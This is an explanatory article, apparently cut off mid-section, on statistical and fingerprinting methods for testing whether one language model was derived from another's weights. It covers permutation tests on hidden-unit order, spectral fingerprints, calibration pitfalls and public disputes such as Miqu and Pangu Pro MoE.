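# Testing whether one language model derives from another: what weights, token probabilities and text samples each allow an auditor to show

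## What does a provenance check ask, and what access can an auditor be given?

A provenance check tries to establish whether a language model began as an altered copy of a particular earlier model. Developers build a language model, which is a program that predicts text, by adjusting billions of numbers over a long and expensive training run. Anyone who later obtains a copy of those numbers can alter them slightly and have a new model for a small fraction of the cost.

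Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a typical dispute. Company A releases a model under a licence that restricts commercial use or modification. Startup B downloads it, adapts it, and announces that it has trained its own model from scratch. Company A objects that B's model is a derivative, meaning that it was made by changing the weights of another model. In this dispute, A's model is the source model and B's is the suspect model. The evidence available to an auditor depends heavily on whether B publishes its model for download or offers only a chat service.

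One reason to check a model's provenance is to enforce its licence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta's terms require products that use its Llama 3 models to carry the notice "Built with Meta Llama 3". Nobody can enforce that without knowing which model a product runs on. Another reason is to test claims of independent development. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) cites a public dispute over unauthorised derivation that involved Llama-3-V and MiniCPM-V, which both take images as well as text. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

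Nikolić and colleagues point out that when an audit finds a security or privacy fault in a base model, an organisation also needs provenance information to find the derived models in use before it can withdraw or retrain them. A false accusation may start a lawsuit or make a team scrap a sound model, while a missed derivative stays in use with the fault.

### Weights, training and output

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine what the model computes. A training run starts with random weights. It then goes through a large body of text in batches, usually in shuffled order, and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the text slightly better. Every ordinary run therefore involves two random choices, the initial weights and the order of the data.

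Both affect the finished model. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 models in five sizes on the same text with the same settings, varying only these two choices. Models of the same size mostly reached similar accuracy, but their individual answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The initial weights affect a model's predictions even before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), Li, Tong and colleagues fed 10,000 random sequences to untrained models with 1.2 billion parameters. With one random start, the model's most common prediction was a token it gave for 6.35% of the inputs. With another, it was a different token, given for 10.20%. If predictions were spread evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token would be predicted for 0.002%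 of the inputs.

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's weights rather than random ones and trains them further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of texts. A developer can also make a derivative by pruning a model (removing parts of it), quantizing it (storing the weights at lower precision) or merging it with another (combining their weights). All four methods reuse the source model's weights, whereas distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, copies none of them.

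A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. If a model gives 0.5 to the first token and 0.2 to the second, the two together have probability 0.1. These products become tiny for long passages, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities, called logprobs, instead.

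The program writes by sampling, which means drawing one token according to the probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely tokens. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these stay the same at *T* = 1 and become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at *T* = 0.5. At *T* = 0, the program always picks the most likely token. Temperature matters to an auditor because text written at a low setting gives little evidence about the less likely candidates.

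### What a statistical test reports

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis. In a provenance check, this is usually some form of independence, meaning that the suspect model does not depend on the random choices made in the source model's training run. The auditor computes a test statistic, a number designed to be high for derivatives. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least that high if the null hypothesis is true.

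An auditor can compute an exact p-value when somebody made a random choice in a known way. Suppose the source's developer shuffled the training data, so that every other order was equally likely. The auditor computes the statistic for the real order and for 99 fresh shuffles. If the suspect is independent of the source, the real order will rank first among the hundred only one time in a hundred. If *b* of *m* fresh shuffles score at least as high as the real one, then *p* = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). The probability that the suspect is a derivative also depends on how plausible the accusation was beforehand, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that this probability is 99%.

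A false positive is an independent model that the test flags as a derivative. The auditor sets how often this happens by choosing a p-value threshold, such as 0.05, but even a low rate adds up over many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models, and 141 of those pairs were independent. A threshold of 0.05 would flag about seven of the 141 by chance, so it helps that some tests can reach p-values far below 0.05. Power is the probability that a test detects a real derivative. Nikolić and colleagues report a closely related figure, recall, which is the share of real derivatives that their test caught. Their recall was 80–90%, and their precision, the share of flagged pairs that were real derivatives, was 90–95%.

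Some methods produce only a similarity score, without a p-value. The usual summary of their accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a random pair of models from the same lineage scores higher than a random pair from different lineages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared models by the overlap between their 20 most likely next tokens on 250 fixed prompts, read from a layer near the output, and obtained an AUROC of 0.859. An auditor cannot work out from that figure how often an accusation against a particular suspect would be wrong. Wu and colleagues warn that scores for related and unrelated pairs overlap, and they offer their values only as reference ranges.

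### Levels of access to the suspect

An auditor may have the whole suspect model or only a few pages of text it wrote. The table lists the levels of access from most to least, and its last column shows how to produce each level from the one above it.

| Level | What the auditor has | How to produce it from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Weights access | All parameters and the architecture, hence every output, internal activation and gradient | – |
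| Scoring access | The probability the model gives to each token of any text the auditor submits | Run the model on the text and read off the probabilities |
| Generation access with some probabilities | Replies to the auditor's prompts, with probabilities for the chosen tokens or for the few likeliest | Score every possible next token, keep the top few, draw one, repeat |
| Generation access, tokens only | Replies to the auditor's prompts and nothing else | Discard the probabilities |
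| Text-only access | Text the model has written, from prompts the auditor neither chose nor knows | Collect replies and set the prompts aside |

Some of these steps take many queries. Producing one token from scoring access alone could take 50,000, one for each entry in the vocabulary. Every step still works in principle. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the same reasoning when they call text-only access the harder setting, since an auditor who can query the model can always generate text from it. An auditor with more access can therefore run every test available with less, so the best test at a higher level of access is at least as powerful as the best test at a lower one.

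A test may not make full use of the auditor's access. Zhu and colleagues had the weights of every model in their study, but as a baseline they compared only the models' next-token probabilities. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to the original LLaMA, which came from a separate training run, than to its own derivative, CodeLlama. Their tests on the weights sorted the same pairs correctly. Reading a model's internal layers does not always help either. Wu and colleagues' fingerprint (a set of features used to recognise a model and its relatives) had an AUROC of 0.72 when read a quarter of the way through the network and 0.90 at the output. The five most likely output tokens alone gave 0.87, so an auditor who used this method on early layers would do worse than one who saw only those tokens.

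Existing methods still work better with weights than with outputs. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites benchmark results in which weight-level methods were markedly more reliable than output-based ones, and attributes the gap to outputs being more random and less stable. An operator can also interfere with outputs. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that a customiser who expects a check might add noise to the output probabilities, but their method does not cover this case.

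The literature mostly sorts access into "white-box" and "black-box", but papers use "black-box" so broadly that two results with that label may rest on very different evidence. Nikolić and colleagues use it for access to predicted tokens alone, while Huang and colleagues include output probabilities. Kuditipudi and colleagues apply it both to scoring any text and to reading text from unknown prompts, which are near opposite ends of the table. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses a middle term, "gray-box", for interfaces that return token probabilities, and notes that many commercial services return them.

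### What the auditor holds on the source side

A check compares two things, so access to the source matters as well. The auditor may have the source model's weights or its training transcript, or may only be able to send it queries. A training transcript lists the training examples in the order the model was trained on them.

Which test an auditor can run depends on what they can access. The test by Zhu and colleagues requires the weights of both models and computes p-values by permuting the source's internal units. Kuditipudi and colleagues use the transcript of the source's training to check whether the suspect gives higher probability to examples that came late in that training. The test by Nikolić and colleagues requires only queries to both models, plus a set of unrelated control models to show how much agreement to expect between models when neither derives from the other.

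Each level of access to the suspect includes the levels below it, but weights and transcript are separate kinds of access. An auditor can't get the order of the training data from the weights, and would have to repeat the training run to get the weights from the transcript. Company A, as the developer, would normally hold both. An outside auditor often has the weights of an openly released model but no transcript, because developers hesitate to disclose training data that might prompt copyright claims or help competitors. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could compromise by revealing the order of one harmless part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. Some research models do have full transcripts. For example, van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled data for their runs.

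### Three claims that tests address

"Independent" has a different meaning in each of these three lines of work.

Zhu and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two models were randomly initialised independently of each other. They treat only the initial weights as random and everything else, including the choice and order of the data, as part of a fixed procedure. Two models with separately drawn initial weights therefore count as independent even if both trained on identical text or one learned from the other's outputs. To check that close similarity would not cause false positives, they trained two models of the same design on the same corpus, with separate initial weights and separate shuffles. They ran four weight-based tests at each of four checkpoints, and one of the sixteen p-values fell below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce.

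Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the source model's training data to test for independence. Their null hypothesis is that the suspect model, or its text, is statistically independent of the source's transcript, which records that order. The test requires that the developer shuffled the data. Because only the order matters, a suspect trained on exactly the same documents in its own random order satisfies the null hypothesis.

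Nikolić and colleagues test for resemblance. They send the suspect and source models the same random prompts and measure the proportion *μ* on which the first predicted token agrees. They then test whether the suspect agrees with the source more often than with each of the control models, and conclude that it descends from the source only if this holds for every control. The calculation does not use any random choice made in the source's training, so the p-value applies only to resemblance. Inferring descent from resemblance relies on the observation that derivatives usually stay close to their parents.

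That step can fail when models share data. Wu and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.22 between models with no documented relationship and 0.39 between fine-tuned models and their bases. Models of equal size trained on the same corpus in different orders averaged 0.51, higher than the fine-tuned models, though both of these last two averages come from only three pairs each. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the agreement measure of Nikolić and colleagues to Pythia-1.4b, an open research model. Pythia-1.4b matched a separately trained sibling on 79.8% of prompts and one of its own fine-tunes on 77.1%. With the original control models, the test would have classified the sibling as a relative, with a p-value of about 0.00001. Nikolić and colleagues had noted that shared training data could cause false positives.

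### A case in which the three disagree

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models from identical initial weights on the same corpus, shuffled differently for each model. None of these models is a copy of another's finished weights.

The hypothesis of independent initialisation is false here, and a good enough test on the weights should reject it, because training does not erase the starting point. In *SeedPrints* (2025), Tong, Wang and colleagues trained small models on about 10 billion tokens, and each still matched its own initial state with p below 0.01. Models with different initial seeds gave p-values between 0.21 and 0.68.

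The second model is independent of the first model's data order because the two shuffles were unrelated. A training-order test would therefore flag the pair no more often than its false-positive threshold allows.

The two models would very probably behave more alike than unrelated models. Suzuki and colleagues trained a classifier to name the model that wrote a given text. For six public models with different training data, it was right 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% by chance. For three models that differed only in initial weights and data order, it was right 46.1% of the time, against 33.3% by chance. When only the data order differed, the classifier still beat chance, but its accuracy fell as training went on.

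The original Pythia models, which are public, are an example of the reverse case. They share one data order but differ in size, so none is a fine-tune of another. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested them against that order and obtained p-values from about 10⁻²³ for the 1.4-billion-parameter model to about 10⁻¹⁸⁴ for the largest. These results correctly show that all of the models depended on the order, but they don't prove that one model descends from another.

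| Relation between the two models | Independent initial weights? | Independent of the source's data order? | Closer in behaviour than unrelated models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect is a fine-tune of the source | No | No | Usually |
| Same initial weights, data reshuffled | No | Yes | Very probably |
| Same data order, different initial weights | Yes | No | Probably |
| Same data, both random choices made afresh | Yes | Yes | Often |
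| Different data, both random choices made afresh | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

If a test showed only that the two models behave alike, Startup B could say that it used the same public data as Company A, and the finding alone would not refute this. If a test rejected the hypothesis that the models' initial weights were independent, B would have to explain why its training started from A's random numbers. One possible explanation is that both companies ran the same code with the same seed. A match with the private order of A's training data would be even harder to explain innocently.

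## What can an auditor prove with the full weights of both models?

An auditor who has both sets of weights can test whether the two models were trained from the same random starting point, and can calculate the exact probability that the evidence would arise by coincidence. The test by Zhu and colleagues uses the order of the units inside each model's layers, a detail of every training run that has no effect on what the model does.

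### The order of the hidden units

A Llama-type model is a stack of blocks, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter versions. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward layer turns its input into several thousand intermediate numbers and combines these into an output. Each intermediate number comes from one hidden unit. For an input *x*, the layer computes

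*D*(σ(*Gx*) ⊙ *Ux*)

Here *G* and *U* are matrices with one row per hidden unit, *D* has one column per hidden unit, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Unit 5, for example, consists of row 5 of *G*, row 5 of *U* and column 5 of *D*.

The last step adds up the contributions of all the units, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Anyone can therefore swap unit 5 with unit 900, moving their rows and columns together, and the model will respond to every input exactly as before. A layer with 10 units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Each layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units, so the number of orderings has more than 53,000 digits.

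Random initialisation makes every ordering of a layer's units equally likely, and training preserves the ordering it starts with. If two units had begun in each other's places, the usual training algorithms would have produced the same model with those two units swapped. Two developers who draw their initial weights separately therefore end up with unrelated orderings, even if their layers learn similar things. Fine-tuning changes each unit a little but leaves it in position, so unit 900 of a derivative still resembles unit 900 of its parent more than any of the parent's other units.

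### The steps of the test

For each layer, the auditor takes a matrix from each model, with one row per hidden unit. The matrix can be *U* itself or a record of the units' values on a set of inputs. The test then has five steps.

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every row of one matrix and every row of the other. Cosine similarity is 1 for rows that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.
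2. Find the one-to-one matching of rows with the highest total similarity. This is a standard assignment problem with efficient exact solutions. Let π(*i*) be the unit in the second model that matches unit *i* in the first.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the matching and the identity order 1, 2, …, *h*, where *h* is the number of units: *r* = 1 − 6 Σ(π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)). If every unit matches its counterpart in the same position, *r* is 1. For a random matching it is close to 0.
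4. Convert *r* to a p-value. Compute *t* = *r*√((*h* − 2)/(1 − *r*²)) and look up how often a Student *t* variable with *h* − 2 degrees of freedom exceeds it.
5. Combine the p-values of all *L* blocks by Fisher's method: add up their natural logarithms, multiply by −2, and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom.

In a layer with four units, all 24 matchings are equally likely if the models are independent, so a perfect match happens by chance once in 24 times. If the best matching instead swaps the last two units, the squared displacements add up to 2 and *r* is 0.8. Four of the 24 matchings do at least this well (the perfect one and the three that swap two neighbours), so the p-value is 4/24, or about 0.17. Four units are too few to prove much, but with ten units a perfect match happens by chance only once in 3,628,800 times, and real layers have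 thousands of units.

The formula in step 4 approximates this kind of count. It is poor for four units, giving 0.10 instead of 0.17, but very accurate for thousands of units at ordinary thresholds. Far out in the tail, the exponents it gives are only rough, but the error would not change any decision.

Fisher's method adds a lot of power. If each of 32 blocks gave an unremarkable p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about 0.00000002. The method requires the p-values to be independent, and they are, because anyone can reorder the units of one block without affecting the others, so each block's ordering is a separate random draw.

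### Why the p-value is exact

The matching procedure builds on a more general test that works with any measure of similarity between two models. The auditor computes the measure for the real pair, recomputes it with the source replaced by copies whose hidden units have been shuffled, and gets the p-value from the real pair's rank among the results, just as with shuffled training data. Zhu and colleagues can make these copies without retraining because a shuffled model is exactly what the same training run would have produced from shuffled initial weights.

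With 99 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, and each further decimal place takes ten times as much computing. The matching procedure avoids this extra computing because its result has the same known distribution for every pair of independent models.

The proof requires that every ordering of the units be equally likely at initialisation and that training treat all units alike. Standard algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam meet the second condition, but an algorithm that set a unit's learning rate by its position would not. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, needs a slightly more general version of the proof, which Zhu and colleagues supply. The two models must also have the same architecture, so that position 900 means the same thing in both.

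Only one of the two models has to meet the conditions on initialisation and training, so Company A can rely on what it knows about its own training run without trusting Startup B's account of how it trained its model. B can still evade the exact test by shuffling its model's units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues offer a more robust test for that case, but it lacks the same guarantee. A dishonest accuser could also rig the exact test by reordering its own model's units to match the suspect's before handing over the weights, so the auditor should use a copy of the source model that predates the dispute.

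The p-value is valid whatever data the models trained on. Shared data may lead two models to develop similar units, but it does not make those units more likely to occupy the same positions. Distillation does not either, because a model's outputs do not depend on the order of its hidden units, so a student model cannot learn that order from them.

### Results on public models

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. Developers trained six of them from scratch and derived the other 15 from those six. The test detected all 69 dependent pairs among the 210, counting two fine-tunes of the same parent as dependent. Whether it matched weights or activations, the p-value for every dependent pair was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can store at full precision. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama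 2-7B.

| Compared with Llama 2-7B | Dependent? | p, distance between weights (99 shuffles) | p, matched weights | p, matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (the original) | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
| CodeLlama | Yes | 0.01 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |
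| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | < 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ |

Earlier researchers had dismissed the plain distance between weights as unreliable because some dependent pairs lie further apart than some independent ones. Zhu and colleagues used the same kind of distance and separated the pairs perfectly, as the distance column shows. They say this is probably because comparing each distance with those of shuffled copies puts all the pairs on a common scale.

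Llemma, a mathematics model, is the hardest case in the table. It descends from Llama 2 through CodeLlama and was trained on 750 billion more tokens, 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2. This additional training did not change the order of the units enough to weaken the result.

Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of the leaked Miqu-70B with those of Llama 2-70B and again got a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. The same comparison gave p-values of 0.57 for Llama 3.1-70B and 0.54 for Palmyra-Fin-70B, which both have Llama 2-70B's architecture, so a shared architecture does not explain Miqu's low p-value.

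The false-alarm check compared two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on the same corpus from different initial weights, with the last comparison made after 18 billion tokens. None of the three exact tests gave a p-value below 0.06, and the only result below 0.05 came from the robust test. Eighteen billion tokens is a small fraction of a full training run, but the main evidence against false alarms is the proof, and the experiment only confirms it.

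An auditor can run the same matching on individual matrices to find out which parts two models share. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model that takes some of its layers from Mistral-7B. In the first block, one of the attention matrices gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, while *U* gave 0.72.

A tiny p-value shows that two models share an origin, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot tell a parent and child from two children of the same parent. For example, Vicuna 1.5 and Llemma count as dependent although neither derives from the other. If Company A had started from a public model, Startup B could respond to a positive result by saying that it had started from the same one. Company A would then need other evidence, such as release dates or a comparison of both models with the public one.

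### Fingerprints that ignore the order

Most weight-based methods published in 2025 and 2026 instead reduce each model to a fingerprint that stays the same when someone reorders its units, then measure how similar the two fingerprints are. This protects them against the reordering that defeats the exact test.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) builds a fingerprint from the attention layers, where the query matrix *W*<sub>Q</sub> and the key matrix *W*<sub>K</sub> determine how strongly each token draws on the others. An adversary can multiply one of these by an invertible matrix and cancel the effect in the other, which changes both matrices but not the model's behaviour or the product *W*<sub>Q</sub>*W*<sub>K</sub>ᵀ. Permuting the model's internal coordinates as well reorders the product's rows and columns but preserves its singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along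 a set of perpendicular directions. A small change to a matrix shifts its singular values only slightly, so they should also survive light fine-tuning. SELF combines the largest singular values with the eigenvalues of a second product, *W*<sub>Q</sub>ᵀ*W*<sub>K</sub>, which are also unchanged by these manipulations.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a fingerprint from the singular values of the gate matrix *G*. For each layer, the method computes a number that is low when a few directions account for most of the stretching and high when the stretching is spread over many. It then averages these numbers within eight segments of the model, from the first layers to the last, and the list of eight averages is the fingerprint. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between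 their lists.

*Who Built This Model?* by Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tracks how the overall size of the weights, calculated from the squared singular values, rises and falls from layer to layer. The score is meant to detect models from the same developer's training pipeline as well as copies, so Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B should score higher than two unrelated models. Models in such a series are mostly pretrained separately, so a fairly high score does not show that one began as a copy of the other.

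*Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) can compare models with different sizes and vocabularies. It expresses what each layer does in terms of the tokens that both models share, then measures the angle between the spaces that the two sets of layers span. The angle ranges from 0 for identical models to a maximum of π/2 (about 1.571). The median angle was 0.141 between fine-tuned models and their bases, and 1.568 between independent models.

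### Why a score is not a p-value

An auditor cannot turn these scores into exact p-values by shuffling the source's units, even though the shuffling test accepts any measure of similarity. A fingerprint that ignores order is the same for every shuffled copy, so all the scores tie and the comparison is uninformative. Zhu and colleagues had the same problem when they compared models by their outputs, which do not depend on the order of the units either, and could report only the raw values. Ignoring order makes a fingerprint harder to evade, but it also discards the random ordering that made the exact calculation possible.

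The auditor must choose a threshold using pairs of models whose relationship is already known. He et al. first tested 29 pairs. The lowest score among models related by ordinary fine-tuning was 0.97, and the highest among unrelated models was 0.23. They then tested 120 pairs drawn from 25 models. With a threshold of 0.9, the method correctly identified 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly flagged 4 of 90 unrelated ones. The AUROC was 0.987.

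Those four errors show why a formula can't supply the missing p-value. If a fingerprint were eight independent random numbers, two unrelated models would have a squared correlation above 0.9 about three times in 10,000. In the experiment, about one in 22 unrelated pairs did. Layers are not independent draws, and the profiles of unrelated models can rise and fall in similar ways. The results also depended on how many singular values the method kept per layer. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 83% of related pairs with 64 singular values and 43% with 128.

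Scores can be even harder to interpret when they come from a model's internal activations. REEF, a method from 2025, runs the same texts through two models and compares their activations with a measure called CKA, which runs from 0 to 1. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied CKA to two unrelated sets of random numbers with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions, and got a score of 0.976. A corrected formula gave 0.001. But even with the correction, seven unrelated language models scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another, and under REEF, only scores below 0.5 count as a sign that models are unrelated. Most of these scores fell when Tang and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, which suggests that training makes models more alike.

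### How well the best methods do

Ritch compares several methods on 60 related and 90 unrelated model pairs. The related pairs include models derived by fine-tuning, continued pretraining and pruning. In the table, "Trace" is Chen and colleagues' score, HuRef uses products of attention and feed-forward matrices, and AWM aligns two models' attention matrices before comparing them.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC | Related pairs caught when 1% of unrelated pairs pass |
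|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Aligned attention weights | 1.000 | 100% |
| Spanner | Spaces spanned by layers | 0.991 | 96.7% |
| Trace | Size of weights by layer | 0.959 | 66.7% |
| HuRef | Products of weight matrices | 0.957 | 86.7% |
| REEF | Internal activations | 0.778 | 30% |

AWM's developers assembled these pairs, which may favour their method. Spanner missed two of them. In one, Meta pruned Llama 3.1-8B to make Llama 3.2-1B, then trained the result at length on the outputs of larger models. The other looks like a mistake in the benchmark, because the supposed derivative's documentation names a different parent.

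In Ritch's larger test of 117 models, Spanner distinguished 83 documented parent–child pairs from pairs of models made by different developers with an AUROC of 0.9994. It missed only the same pruned Llama model.

A method that raises no false alarms on a benchmark of 90 unrelated pairs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3%, or higher if the pairs have models in common, as they usually do. That rate may be acceptable for screening a large collection, but such a benchmark result is far weaker evidence against a particular company than a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸.

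Heavy further training also brings scores close to those of unrelated models. Ritch measured a median distance of 1.441 for nine pairs in which one model had gone through continued pretraining. That is close to the maximum of 1.571, and it counts as evidence of a relationship only because independent pairs cluster so tightly around 1.568.

### A fingerprint with a p-value

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) presents MDIR, a method that gives p-values even if the two models order their coordinates differently. MDIR starts from the embedding matrix, which stores a list of *n* numbers for each token. For the tokens that both models share, it computes the rotation that best maps one model's lists onto the other's. This rotation should look random unless the models are related, in which case it should leave the coordinates nearly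 in place or merely reorder them.

MDIR then searches for the reordering closest to the rotation and measures their agreement by a number *c*, which equals *n* for a perfect fit. The p-value is at most about *n*! × exp(−*c*²/2), where the factor *n*! accounts for searching every possible reordering. With *n* = 896, this bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, unless *c* exceeds about 102.

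Zhang and Goldstein used the bound in an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 coordinates. They replaced its embeddings with new ones trained from scratch for a different vocabulary, and started the rest of the network from its old weights. After 1.64 billion tokens, *c* was 94.5, which is not significant. After 3.28 billion, it was 179.6, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The new embeddings had aligned with the old coordinates because the rest of the network still used those coordinates.

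MDIR was the first method to reach both an AUROC and an accuracy of 1.000 on LeaFBench, a benchmark for recognising derived models. Any p-value threshold from 0.001 down to 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ would have given the same classifications. The method also identified every known relationship among 25 further models. As a control, Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, one for each combination of two random seeds and two datasets. Models with the same seed matched clearly, but those with different seeds showed no significant match, even when trained on the same data.

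These p-values require a stronger assumption than those of Zhu and colleagues. MDIR assumes that every rotation is equally likely for independent models, which requires training to treat all directions alike, not just all units. Simple gradient descent does this. AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, does not, and Zhang and Goldstein argue only that it probably comes close. They also leave a constant out of the formula. The p-values are so small that neither problem is likely to change a verdict, but the guarantee is not exact, unlike the permutation test's.

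### Searching large collections

Scores have practical advantages when an auditor has many models and no particular suspect. Ritch estimates that Spanner could compare 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with one another in about 17 hours for $30 of computing, not counting downloads, while AWM would take 86 days and cost $3,704. Distances can also rank several candidate parents. The exact test can't rank close relatives because their p-values are all too small for a computer to store.

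Ritch used Spanner to check 101 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and may name the parent of each one. In two cases the distance to the named parent was 1.571, as for unrelated models. Other models were related to their named parent but much closer to another model. Eight of them listed Qwen3-1.7B, the version tuned to follow instructions, and were at a distance of 0.287 from it, but at most 0.004 from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the version before that tuning. A direct comparison of the weights gave the same result, with a difference of 9.5% from the listed parent and 0.09% from the base model.

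## When do comparisons of weights mislead?

Unrelated models can have similar weights because of something that most models share, and a copy's weights can look unrelated to those of its source. To interpret a similarity score, an auditor needs to know what unrelated models would score on the same measure.

### Raw and calibrated similarity

The plain distance between two sets of weights can put an unrelated model closer to the source than a real derivative. Treat a layer's weights as one long list of numbers, *a* for the source and *b* for the suspect. The squared distance between them is

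|*a* − *b*|² = |*a*|² + |*b*|² − 2 *a*·*b*

Euclidean distance can make an unrelated model look closer to the source than a real derivative. If each model's weights are written as a list of numbers, the squared distance between two lists is the sum of their squared norms minus twice the sum of the products of matching entries. Only the sum of products depends on whether the lists line up. The norms measure how large the weights are, which varies from one training run to another. Suppose the source has a norm of 10. A heavily retrained derivative, also with a norm of 10 and with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the source, lies at a distance of 11.0. An unrelated model with a norm of 4 and a cosine similarity of about 0 lies closer, at 10.8.

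Shuffling the source's units corrects this error, because it reorders the entries of *a* without changing its length. Shuffled copies of the source would be about 14.1 from the derivative, well above the source's real distance of 11.0. They would be about 10.8 from the unrelated model, about the same distance as the source itself. Zhu and colleagues used this correction to get reliable results from a measure that earlier researchers had found unreliable.

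Normalisation weights are especially easy to misread. They rescale the data that passes between layers, with one number for each coordinate. These numbers usually start at 1, and training moves them up or down. If two unrelated models have the weights (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9), the cosine similarity is 0.99, even though their deviations from 1 are uncorrelated. Subtracting each list's average from its entries reduces the similarity to 0.

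Longer lists behave the same way. If two unrelated lists both have mean 1 and standard deviation *s*, their cosine similarity is about 1/(1 + *s*²), or 0.99 for *s* = 0.1 and 0.92 for *s* = 0.3. If the auditor shuffled one list and compared them again, the score would be just as high, which would show that it isn't evidence of derivation.

Most weight matrices have entries that average about zero, so raw cosine similarity is far more informative for them than for weights with an average far from zero. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares models using small samples of their weights. A quantized copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

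Internal activations, too, can be very similar in unrelated models. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that, for every pair of models tested, layers at similar depths had more similar activations than layers at different depths. Zhang and Goldstein found that REEF, the activation-based method, gave scores above 0.9 to some pairs of layers from Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, which have no known relationship. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, measured a score of the same kind at only 0.74 for Vicuna 1.5 and Llama 2-7B-chat, which both descend from Llama 2. The experiments used different set-ups, but they suggest that no single threshold would work for both.

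The choice of input text also affects these scores. Zhang and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser could choose inputs that make two unrelated models look alike without changing either model, so neither side in a dispute should choose the inputs alone.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 72 billion parameters. In this design, a layer has several feed-forward networks and uses only some of them for each token. A developer can build such a model by copying an ordinary model's feed-forward layers several times and training the result further, which is called upcycling.

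Four days after the release, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* on GitHub. In this analysis, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) alleged that Huawei had upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They computed the standard deviation of the entries in each layer's query, key, value and output attention matrices, which gave four curves per model across its layers. They then rescaled each curve to mean 0 and variance 1 and correlated it with the other model's corresponding curve.

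The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The feed-forward layers of Pangu and Qwen also had similar curves. Yoon and colleagues left out normalisation weights because a developer can easily change them.

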